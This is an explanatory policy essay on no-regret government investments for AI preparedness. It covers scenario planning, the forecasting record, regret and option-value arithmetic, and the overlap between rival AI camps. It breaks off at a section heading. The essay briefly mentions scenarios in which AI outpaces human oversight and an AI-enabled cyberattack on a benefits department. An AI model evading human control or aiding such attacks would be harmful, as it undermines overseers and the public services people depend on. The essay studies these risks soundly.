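# No-regret investments for government AI preparedness: evaluation expertise, regulator capability, cyber resilience and dependency mapping

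## Why prepare for AI without relying on a forecast?

A government prepares for artificial intelligence (AI) by building up the staff, systems and legal powers it will want if AI becomes far more capable or far more widely used than it is today. A no-regret investment leaves the government better off than if it had not spent the money, in every future it considers plausible. Policy researchers and officials have proposed five capabilities as candidates: independent testing of AI systems, regulators with enough skilled staff, computer systems that withstand attack, a map of the state's dependence on AI suppliers, and a way of learning from incidents.

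The case for no-regret investments starts with AI capabilities advancing faster than public bodies change. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tracks the length of the software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. That length grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which cautions that the measure covers one kind of task at partial reliability. *British government takes services offline following ‘cyber incident’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government had admitted earlier in the year, with about four years left, that it could not meet its own 2030 target for securing every government organisation against known cyber vulnerabilities.

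State capacity takes a long time to build. It consists of the staff, skills, information, tools and legal powers a government uses to carry out its decisions. Laws do little without it, as Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), shows in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* with an example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

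### The range of futures

If everyone agreed on where AI was heading, a government could work backwards from the destination and hire accordingly. Nobody agrees. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), at a European think tank called the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), drew up five trajectories to cover the main possibilities. Two questions separate them, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* explains: whether AI that automates research brings rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced systems. The think tank restated the five in a later report on policy, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*:

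- Plateau: AI keeps improving, with diminishing returns, because good training data run short and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) stay unreliable. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, spread widely, and misuse becomes easier.
- Big AI: Progress continues at its current pace and a few firms pull away, because hardly anyone else can afford to train the best systems. The worry for governments is dependence on suppliers who can restrict access or dictate terms.
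- Arms Race: The United States and China make AI a main field of their rivalry, tighten export controls and put safety second. Other countries come under pressure to choose a side.
- Diplomacy: A serious AI incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, brings governments together to negotiate safety standards, ways of checking compliance and perhaps pauses in development.
- Takeoff: AI systems fully automate their own research and development, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Science and living standards advance quickly, and human oversight becomes hard to maintain.

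A policy that suits one of these scenarios can be wasteful or harmful in another. Heavy public spending to catch up with the leading AI developers might look wise in Big AI, where the alternative is dependence. In Plateau, the leaders' advantage shrinks anyway, and the same money would do more good helping hospitals and small firms use existing models. The Centre for Future Generations calls this a "strategic trap" because a government that commits to one future is badly unprepared for the others, while one that waits for clarity may lose the chance to act. Waiting is especially harmful in Takeoff, since a state could not build new capacity fast enough once the takeoff had begun. The think tank therefore looked for policies that do reasonably well in all five scenarios.

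British officials work in a similar way. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science, which runs the government's long-range planning exercises, published five scenarios of its own, in which AI progress variously slows, continues or takes off. It declined to say how likely each one is because it distinguishes risk, which a planner can calculate, from deep uncertainty, where even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete and more data will not settle the matter. Departments are supposed to test their plans against every scenario.

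Scenarios can go out of date too. In the 2025 version of Plateau, a shortage of data and investment had flattened progress by late 2026, and major incidents in areas such as cybersecurity had remained rare. It is now late 2026, and neither is true. The original timetable was wrong, but progress could still flatten later, at a much higher level, so a slow future still belongs on the list of scenarios.

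### How well forecasters have done

The main alternative to planning for five futures is to plan for the best available forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published on 24 October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI predictions with events. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated the pace of progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies overestimated the pace slightly, and what they expected within six months tended to arrive within six to 18 months.

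| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics | Todd, August 2025 | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, August 2025 | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
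| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Some forecasts missed by much more than others. The superforecasters' revenue figure came true less than a year early, which a budget could absorb. The researchers' median on mathematics was off by nearly three decades. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. The forecasts missed partly because AI progress sped up in 2024 and nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Todd's numbers often fell midway between the old trend and the new one.

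Forecasts can still be useful. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a separate survey in which 421 people made predictions about 2025. Most were recruited through a newsletter and social media, and many were junior AI professionals. Their median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic on a test of fixing real software bugs. They did worse on matters closer to a government's own work. They expected a score of 62% on a test of professional-level hacking tasks, and the models reached 82%. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They also predicted only about half the actual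 revenue of three leading companies, and overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

Some forecasters were very good on some questions, but a minister would have had to know beforehand which forecasters to trust. In August 2025 Todd expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, while the larger group, which had answered earlier, expected 40% by the end of 2025. Credentials are a poor guide to accuracy. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of a 2022 tournament on existential risk, found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and subject experts on short-run questions. Both groups were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public but no more accurate than simple algorithms.

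The errors mostly point the same way, which gives a government some reason to adjust the expert forecast towards faster progress. After Todd's review, it would be hard to defend a plan that treats Plateau as the default and doesn't take Takeoff seriously. But the errors come from only 18 months, during which a new trend happened to hold, and a correction fitted to that period would fail badly if the trend broke. A government also needs to know more than how fast AI will progress. Arms Race and Diplomacy, for example, differ mainly in how states behave, which mathematics scores don't predict.

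Better forecasting will help, up to a point. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reported in November that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear whether they can handle conditional questions ("if this happens, how does that change?"), and most policy choices are questions of this kind. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* recommends that governments pair scenarios with specific, quantified projections. This seems the right use of forecasts, because they can help governments decide how much to spend and how soon without the whole plan depending on them.

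### Who does the work

Much of the debate over AI policy concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments learn about these models partly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold.

In Britain this is the job of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation with over a hundred technical experts, by Narayan's count. It tests frontier models, studies how to make them safer and advises ministers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates models with national security in mind and helps develop technical standards. The European Commission's AI Office instead supervises, under the EU AI Act, the companies that provide general-purpose AI models.

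Most AI that affects ordinary people comes under older public bodies. Sector regulators, such as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the US Food and Drug Administration, each oversee an industry or type of product, and therefore the AI in it. National cyber agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warn of threats, publish guidance and help organisations that are attacked.

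These bodies work closely with the technology but still lack a clear view of where it leads. AISI's directors wrote to the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

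### What the five capabilities mean for a benefit payment

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, and spends more than any other department. It suffered a cyberattack on 26 November 2026. The next morning, the DWP told claimants that it had taken some online services down as a precaution and that regular payments would arrive as normal (DWP, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, 2026). Accounts for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, were back online by 3 December, but the DWP warned claimants that access might come and go at first (Peters, *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*, 2026).

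Cyber resilience is the capability most clearly at stake here. It covers both keeping intruders out and keeping money flowing when they get in, and the department did fairly well at the second. AI has increased the pressure without changing the task. The NCSC had just warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) noted in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that the NCSC stressed that those attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that organisations needed to do the basics.

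The other capabilities also matter to the same payment, though less visibly. If the department wanted an AI model to pick out claims for fraud checks, staff who can run evaluations could find out before launch how often the model flags honest people, and whether it does so more for some groups than for others, without relying on the supplier's claims. If the system still went wrong, claimants would depend on a regulator, probably the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. The regulator could do little with its powers unless someone on its staff could examine the model.

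A dependency map records which public services rely on which suppliers, models, clouds and chips, and how quickly the government could replace each one. For benefits, it would show officials before an attack whether the payment run, online accounts and telephone lines all rely on the same cloud provider. If they do, one failure, or one company's decision to withdraw a product, could stop all three. Payments continued in November while accounts were down, which suggests that those two can run separately.

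Learning from an incident requires knowing what happened, and the public record of this attack is still thin. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the attack was AI-enabled, while Downing Street said only that its speed and nature suggested it was. Martin pointed out that the government had not said whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself, or which agency had made the assessment. The department had found no evidence that customer data was lost. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The review will be most useful if those departments learn how the attackers got in.

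## How can spending be justified without a forecast?

When a department asks for money to hire AI testers, the finance ministry will want to know what the spending would achieve if AI progress stalled next year. The standard method is to estimate the benefit in each possible future, multiply it by the probability of that future, and add up the results. Experts disagree so widely about the probabilities for AI that the total would mean little.

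The ministry can justify a measure without probabilities if it would leave the country better off than doing nothing in every future. If a measure would lose money in one of those futures, or if two good measures compete for the same budget, ministers need some view of how likely each future is, though a rough one is often enough.

### A phrase from climate policy

Governments faced the same problem with global warming. On 30 January 1989 James Baker, the new US Secretary of State, called for "no regrets" action on climate change in a speech to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. All Our Yesterdays' *Jan 30, 1989* sums up the idea as doing things the country would do anyway because they bring other benefits. Washington Monthly quotes Baker's warning in the speech that governments probably could not wait for every uncertainty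 to be resolved. AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* quotes Senator Timothy Wirth, a Democrat, arguing that saving energy would be the right economic and environmental policy even if the theory of global warming was wrong.

The phrase "no regrets" let people who disagreed about warming support the same measures. A government could also use it to justify going no further than those measures. *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (Gray and Rivkin, 1991) set out the Bush administration's international proposals under that name, and the same administration threatened to stay away from the 1992 Rio summit if the agreement there set targets and timetables for rich countries' emissions.

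In 2001 the IPCC's *Working Group III* formally defined a no-regrets policy as one that brings net benefits to society whether or not the climate changes. Side benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner local air, must exceed the policy's costs on their own, because analysts leave out the benefit of avoiding climate change, the policy's main purpose.

A government could apply the same test to AI by ignoring any benefit that depends on AI becoming more capable. Better cyber defences would probably pass, since they also stop ordinary criminals. A laboratory for testing frontier models would be less likely to pass, although it could still check the models that public services already use.

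The IPCC's *No Regrets Options* (2001) also explains that free gains exist only where something is going wrong, such as poor information, distorted prices or bad regulation. An economy that already uses its resources as well as it can has to give something up to cut emissions. Estimates of the cost therefore depended heavily on whether analysts assumed that resources were being wasted to begin with. Studies that built up their estimates sector by sector usually assumed such waste, and sometimes found that cutting emissions saved money. Models of the whole economy usually assumed no waste, and so always found a cost.

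A government that claims to have found a no-regret investment is therefore admitting that it currently does something badly. Britain has already admitted this about cyber security, by conceding that it will miss its own 2030 target. But a government should also ask why it didn't fix the problem earlier. If the reason is low public-sector pay or a shortage of engineers, overcoming it will cost money too. The IPCC found that most costing studies left out some of the costs of putting a policy into practice.

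### Why few measures are free of regret

The phrase later spread to climate adaptation, which means preparing for warming that is already on the way. Preston, Mustelin and Maloney, in *Climate Adaptation Heuristics and the Science/Policy Divide*, searched for it in documents published between 2003 and 2012. They found 108 that seemed to use the idea, counting related terms such as "low regrets" and "win-win". Of these, 71 endorsed it and three criticised it. The rest took no clear position or were about something else.

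Preston and colleagues thought the term "no-regret" deserved more criticism. Some writers used it to mean that a measure had useful side effects, others that it paid off under every climate scenario. They were also vague about whose regret they meant. A truly regret-free measure is hard to imagine, because the money could always have been spent elsewhere and because a measure usually burdens some people and not others.

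Both problems also apply to AI. If a regulator hires a machine-learning engineer whom a hospital also wanted, the hospital is worse off even if the regulator uses the engineer well. A dependency map may save taxpayers money while suppliers pay for much of the paperwork.

Preston and colleagues also worried that no-regret measures tend to be cautious and small, and that people can lose their appetite for action after a single step, which psychologists call single-action bias. Officials who open an AI testing institute, for example, might feel that they have dealt with AI. Preston and colleagues still encouraged officials to take no-regret measures, provided that more ambitious ones followed promptly.

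### A worked example

A no-regret investment has to be better than doing nothing in every future but, despite the name, it doesn't have to be the best choice in any of them.

Suppose a country faces three possible futures. AI could improve little from now on (plateau), keep improving at today's pace (steady), or automate its own research and advance much faster (fast). The government can do nothing, build capability (hire testers, strengthen regulators, secure its systems), or bring in strict licensing now, so that no company may release a powerful model without permission. The table gives invented net payoffs to the country, in billions of pounds.

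| Option | Plateau | Steady | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −6 | −40 |
| Build capability | 0.2 | −2 | −25 |
| Strict licensing now | −12 | −4 | −15 |

Most of the numbers are negative because they measure harm and cost, and exclude any benefits AI brings regardless of the option chosen. Building capability has a small positive value even in the plateau scenario, because the benefits of better security and purchasing slightly exceed the cost of salaries. Licensing scores poorly in the plateau scenario because it holds back useful products for little reason, but it limits the damage most in the fast scenario.

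Write V(a, f) for the payoff of option a in future f. An option dominates inaction if:

V(a, f) > V(do nothing, f) for every future f

Building capability passes the test because it beats doing nothing in all three futures, by 0.2 in plateau, 4 in steady and 15 in fast. Its average advantage is therefore positive whatever probabilities a minister gives the three futures. A minister who gives the fast future a 1 per cent chance and another who gives it 90 per cent should both prefer building capability to doing nothing. Licensing fails the test because it loses 12 in the plateau future.

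The numbers can also illustrate the objection about opportunity cost that Preston and colleagues raised. Suppose the same money, spent on hospital equipment, would bring a net gain of 0.3 in every future. Capability is still better than doing nothing in every future, so it still counts as a no-regret investment. But in the plateau future, the country would have been 0.1 better off with the hospital equipment. Comparing a project only with inaction is therefore a weak test when a finance ministry has other projects it could fund.

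### Regret as a number

Decision theorists use "regret" more precisely. It is the gap between what an option yields in a given future and what the best option for that future would have yielded:

Regret(a, f) = [highest V(b, f) among all available options b] − V(a, f)

The statistician Leonard Savage built a decision rule on this idea around 1950. In RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes explain regret as a comparison with what past decision-makers would have chosen with perfect foresight. In the example, capability is the best option in the plateau and steady scenarios, and licensing is best in the fast scenario. Subtracting each payoff from the best one in its column gives its regret.

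| Option | Plateau | Steady | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| Build capability | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Strict licensing now | 12.2 | 2 | 0 | 12.2 |

A government that follows Savage's rule, minimax regret, chooses the option with the smallest number in the last column, which here is building capability. In the fast future, it would still be £10 billion worse off than if it had chosen licensing, so a no-regret investment can leave a good deal of regret in this technical sense.

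Minimax regret needs no probabilities, so it is attractive when nobody agrees on them. But it has serious faults, and RAND lists several that Savage had already described. Very unlikely disasters can dominate the result, the number of people who hold a view makes no difference, and participants can influence the result by misreporting how much weight they give each future.

The rule's choice also depends on which options are considered. If a moratorium on advanced AI were added, with payoffs of −20, −10 and −5, the rule would not select it, because its largest regret would be 20.2. But the moratorium would raise the best payoff in the fast future from −15 to −5, doubling capability's largest regret to 20 while licensing's stayed at 12.2. The rule would then favour licensing, even though the payoffs for capability and licensing had not changed. A lobby group could exploit this by getting an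 extra option onto the list.

Other rules that avoid forecasts give different answers. A very cautious minister who compares only the worst outcomes would choose licensing, because its worst outcome is −15, against −25 or −40 for the others. A minister who gives every future equal weight would build capability, which averages −8.9 against −10.3 for licensing. But equal weighting is itself a forecast that nobody has researched. Choosing among these rules means deciding how cautious to be, which the formulas don't determine.

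### When probabilities matter

Capability beats inaction at any odds, but the choice between capability and licensing depends on them. The usual method is to compare expected values:

Expected value of a = sum over all futures of p(f) × V(a, f)

Here p(f) is the probability of future f. Suppose ministers give the plateau and steady futures a 25 per cent chance each and the fast future 50 per cent. The expected value is then −21.5 for doing nothing, −12.95 for capability and −11.5 for licensing. Licensing has the highest expected value, although capability ranked first under minimax regret.

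Ministers may not need to agree on exact probabilities. RAND recommends asking how much the probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion. If the plateau and steady futures stay equally likely, licensing becomes a better choice than capability once the fast future is more than about 42 per cent likely. Two ministers who put that probability at 10 and 30 per cent do not need to resolve their disagreement, because both should prefer capability. If they put it at 30 and 60 per cent, the disagreement affects the choice and more evidence would help.

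The value of information measures how much it would help. If the government could learn for certain which future was coming before it chose, it would pick capability in plateau and steady and licensing in fast. The gain from knowing is:

Value of perfect information = expected value of choosing after learning f − highest expected value of choosing now

Choosing after learning is worth 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−15) = −7.95. Choosing now is worth at best −11.5, so perfect information is worth the difference, £3.55 billion. Real evidence is never perfect and is worth less, so £3.55 billion is the most the government should pay for any study, test or forecast bearing on this choice.

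Information about which future is coming is useful only when it could change a decision. If the only choice were between building capability and doing nothing, building capability would be better in every future, so the information would have no value. A ministry that asks for another year of research before making a genuine no-regret investment therefore spends money on research that only delays the investment.

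### From no-regret to low-regret

The example depends on the small payoff of 0.2 that capability earns in the plateau future. If the government overpaid its new specialists and had little use for some of them, so that the payoff fell to −0.5, doing nothing would be better in that future and capability would no longer dominate it. Capability would then be a low-regret investment, which loses a little in some futures and gains much more in others.

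The case for spending has barely weakened, but it now depends on a forecast. Spending on capability loses 0.5 in the plateau scenario and gains 4 in steady or 15 in fast. Doing nothing is therefore better only if plateau is more than 89 per cent likely when steady is the only alternative, or more than about 97 per cent likely when fast is. To justify spending, ministers only have to believe that a plateau is not almost certain, and few people could defend near-certainty after the forecasting record of the past 18 months.

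Officials have a reason to hide a possible loss, because a measure that "pays off in every future" is easier to sell than one that "pays off unless progress stops, in which case we lose £500 million". They are tempted to count vague side benefits until the measure appears to pay off even if progress stops. A government should admit the possible loss and explain why it is worth risking.

### Testing plans against thousands of futures

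Three futures are enough to explain the arithmetic, but planning requires more. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed robust decision making, which uses computers to test policies against a very large number of futures. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the method's aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

Analysts begin with the policies under discussion and everything people know or believe about the problem. They then build what RAND calls a scenario generator, a computer program that calculates the consequences of any set of assumptions. For AI policy, the assumptions might include how fast capabilities grow, how quickly attackers adopt new tools, how long it takes to recruit specialists and how far allies cooperate.

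The analysts test each policy under many combinations of these assumptions and calculate its regret in each. They repeat this with different value judgments, because one group may care most about economic growth and another about preventing a rare catastrophe. A policy is robust if its regret stays small across a wide range of futures and value judgments.

Next, the computer searches for futures in which the policy does badly, and the analysts look for what those futures have in common. In the example, capability does worst when AI takes off and the government keeps to its original plan, so the analysts might add a provision for changing course and run the tests again. RAND found that robust policies are often adaptive, meaning they fix the early steps and set out how later ones will change as evidence comes in.

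With this method, ministers start with a plan and ask what would have to be true for it to be a mistake, whereas they normally ask which future is most likely and what to do about it. They can often agree on an answer even when they disagree about how likely each future is.

It also avoids a weakness of the short scenario lists that the Centre for Future Generations and the Government Office for Science have published for AI. RAND considers any small set of scenarios ultimately arbitrary, with no systematic way to compare policies. It also cites psychological research showing that people favour stories built around one dramatic event over stories of slow change. A list of AI scenarios could easily include a sudden takeoff and omit a civil service that gradually loses the skill to check the work it hands to AI.

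Ranking policies by the share of futures in which each does well in effect assigns probabilities to those futures. If analysts generate 10,000 futures and AI progress is slow in 7,000 of them, such a ranking gives slow progress a 70 per cent probability. Analysts can reduce this problem by looking at which futures a policy fails in, rather than how many.

Not every government wants a robust policy. RAND points out that leaders unhappy with their country's position may care most about the few futures in which they could gain a great deal. A country determined to overtake the leading AI powers might knowingly choose a plan that fails in most futures. A robust policy suits governments that want to share in the gains from AI but worry more about serious losses.

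### The value of being able to act later

The example so far has treated each choice as final. In practice, a government that builds capability can watch what happens and introduce licensing later if necessary. Suppose doing so in the fast future yields −18. This is worse than the −15 from licensing at the start, because the rules arrive late, but much better than the −25 from never licensing.

At the earlier probabilities, the expected value of capability rises from −12.95 to −9.45, which is now better than the −11.5 for licensing. Its largest regret falls from 10 to 3. Licensing at the start is the better choice only if the fast future is more than about 70 per cent likely, up from 42 per cent. More ministers can now agree, because fewer forecasts lead to different choices.

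This gain is option value, the value of being able to act later, when more is known. Economists developed a version of it for natural resources, where some decisions, such as flooding a valley, cannot be reversed. The OECD credits Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, with introducing this version, called "quasi-option value", in 1974. It is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

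Economists later developed a second measure for business investment, named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two relate. Quasi-option value is what learning adds once the government has decided to keep its options open, which in the example is −9.45 minus −12.95, or 3.5. The Dixit-Pindyck measure is the net advantage of keeping options open and learning, compared here with licensing at once, which is −9.45 minus −11.5, or 2.05. A minister deciding between the two policies should use 2.05, because 3.5 would overstate the advantage of building capability. Neither measure is the same as the value of information in the whole decision, and *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed this for quasi-option value.

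An option has value only if the government uses it in time. If ministers missed the signs or could not pass the law in half of the fast futures, and so switched to licensing in only the other half, the expected value of building capability would be −11.2, barely better than licensing at the start. Building capability remains the better choice only if they switch in at least 41 per cent of those futures. RAND warns that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices. A plan to "build capacity and keep the situation under review" could do the same, so such plans need agreed signposts and triggers.

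### The case for "radical optionality"

The fullest argument for applying this reasoning to AI comes from two legal scholars. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay published in April, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their ability to regulate well later. They want powers to collect information from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, more testing of models, better security at AI laboratories and much more hiring of experts. Their case starts from four assumptions:

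1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
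4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight will take years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth assumption. Governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways of testing models and sharing results, and design legal powers that are flexible but lawful. Winter and Bullock argue that if governments start only when the risks are unmistakable, the best time to act will probably have passed. Waiting works only if the warning comes early enough to leave time to prepare. If a testing institute takes three years to build and the clear signs come 18 months before the danger, a government that waited for them will be 18 months late. A gap of that size is plausible at the pace METR has measured.

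Strict rules made too early have the opposite problem, because they can be out of date almost at once. California's SB 1047 bill, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, updating the threshold would have required another law. New laws are hard to pass, and Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023. Option value is highest in this situation, where the facts change much faster than the rules.

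Building capacity also costs companies little, according to Winter and Bullock. They cite a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later dropped, which they say would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department once every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost of their programme, and they think governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount. They argue that even with a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money, a 5 per cent chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

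### How a forecast comes back in

That last step is an expected-value calculation. Let C be the cost of a measure, B its benefit if it works, and p the chance that it works. The measure is worth funding if:

p × B > C

If p is 5 per cent, B has to be more than 20 times C. To justify the cost a thousand times over, B has to be 20,000 times C, so a programme costing £100 million would need to bring £2 trillion in benefits if it succeeded. Something that improved the whole course of a new industrial revolution might do that. But Winter and Bullock ask only for a 5 per cent chance of "some positive impact", and a slightly better reporting system could have some positive impact while being worth far less than £2 trillion.

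The 5 per cent also combines two forecasts: the chance that transformative AI arrives while the measure is still useful, and the chance that the measure then makes a difference. A 50 per cent chance of arrival and a 10 per cent chance of making a difference give 5 per cent, and so do the same figures reversed. The chance of making a difference varies between programmes. An official can be confident that transformative AI is coming and still doubt that a particular new office will help.

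Winter and Bullock accept that their argument involves some prediction, and describe their approach as minimising uncertainty rather than eliminating it. In a shorter version published in July, Bullock (2026) asks readers to accept only some possibility of transformative AI within about 15 years, and does not try to persuade people who are certain that the predictions are hype.

No-regret investments can be justified with a much weaker forecast than the ones experts disagree about. They require only a minimum estimate of the chance of transformative AI, one that people who put it at 10, 40 and 80 per cent can all accept. For the decision to start building, this is nearly as good as needing no forecast.

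The argument is much less help in deciding how much to build. In the worked example without the later switch, capability beats doing nothing by an expected £8.55 billion when the fast future has a 50 per cent chance and the other two have 25 per cent each. If plateau has a 95 per cent chance and fast has 5 per cent, the advantage is £0.94 billion. Capability is worth having either way, but the most extra the government should spend on it is nine times higher in the first case. A finance ministry can't treat spending as "almost unlimited" and ignore that difference. It also has to choose among worthwhile programmes, and the argument doesn't help rank them if every one is justified a thousand times over.

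Another drawback of multiplying a small chance by enormous stakes is that it can justify almost anything. Supporters of a moratorium can say that it would be worthwhile for even a 5 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. Winter and Bullock find a similar argument for precaution sound in theory, but reply that slowing AI could also allow catastrophes that AI would have prevented, and that research would continue in authoritarian states. They avoid having to support strict regulation by treating lost innovation as the one loss that really matters. That rests on their view, which they call a rough heuristic, that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. A reader who expects AI to be an exception could accept all four of their assumptions and still choose licensing.

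They also concede that their policies would be mostly redundant if progress levels off and transformative AI is clearly not coming. By their own account, then, much of the programme is a low-regret investment. This weakens their case only slightly, because a modest loss if progress levels off is worth accepting to be ready if it doesn't. But the case still depends on how likely a plateau is, at least for measures with few uses outside transformative AI.

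### What every method still assumes

The list of futures matters more than any other assumption. RAND counts a future as plausible if no available information can refute it. A government that leaves a future off its list is treating it as impossible, which is a forecast made with complete certainty. RAND considers robust decision making most vulnerable to this kind of mistake, and advises analysts to include some futures that may turn out to be impossible, since they can remove them later.

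Adding a single future to the list can mean that an investment no longer counts as no-regret. Suppose that in a fourth future, foreign spies break into the government's new testing centre and steal what it has learned about the models' weaknesses. Doing nothing yields −5 in that future and building capability yields −8, so building capability is no longer better than doing nothing in every future. An investment is no-regret only relative to the futures listed, and the list should include some in which the investment itself causes harm.

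The payoffs are also forecasts. The −25 for capability in the fast future assumes that the government manages to hire its experts and listens to them. A single figure for the whole country also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Under licensing in the plateau future, AI companies and their customers would bear most of the £12 billion loss, and a minister who cares more about one group than another would fill in the table differently.

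These tables also treat the future as independent of what a government does. That is reasonable for a town planning flood defences, which don't affect the weather, but less so for AI. Companies may move or change their products in response to licensing, and a state that can test models well may find it easier to negotiate safety standards with other states. A large country that builds capability may therefore change the odds of each future as well as the payoffs.

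RAND expects decision-makers to finish the exercise knowing which futures and values they have treated as unimportant. A government could publish this information. When it calls an investment no-regret, it could list the futures it tested, the result it estimates in the worst of them, and the other uses of the money it considered.

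## What do people with opposed expectations of AI agree governments should build?

Another way to look for no-regret investments is to ask people who expect very different futures what they would build. If they name the same things, a minister can build them without deciding who is right.

The main proposals overlap most in calling for technical experts inside government and a steady flow of information from AI companies. Most also call for better preparation for cyberattacks or AI incidents. There is much less support for mapping dependence on AI suppliers, or for strengthening the sector regulators that oversee most everyday uses of AI.

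### Two rival camps, one essay

Two works from April 2025 came to represent opposite sides of the debate. *AI 2027*, the scenario whose revenue forecast turned out too low, describes very fast progress. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027*: Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, wrote the first draft after talking to both sides.

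The *AI 2027* camp thinks the next decade could bring superintelligence and even Dyson swarms, vast structures that collect a star's energy. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively for "strong AGI", artificial general intelligence that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper. Those dates were two to four years later than their April estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They doubt that anyone will build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time.

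The essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Both camps want governments to build enough technical expertise to follow what AI can do and how widely people use it. Officials could then help evaluate models, especially where national security is at stake, and organise defences that AI companies can't put in place themselves.

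Both would also require developers of frontier models to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors would check models during training and again at the end. Companies would publish detailed reports explaining why they believe their systems are safe, and whistleblowers and independent researchers would get more legal protection.

Neither camp would give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decision-making. Both want governments to watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly.

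The two camps can want the same capability for different reasons. A government with its own experts could notice early if AI began to automate AI research, the main worry of the *AI 2027* camp. The same experts could help a hospital or tax office introduce AI safely, which would be more useful if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. These different reasons make the agreement better evidence that the capability is worth building, because the case for it doesn't depend on a single argument that could be wrong.

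### How the shared predictions have aged

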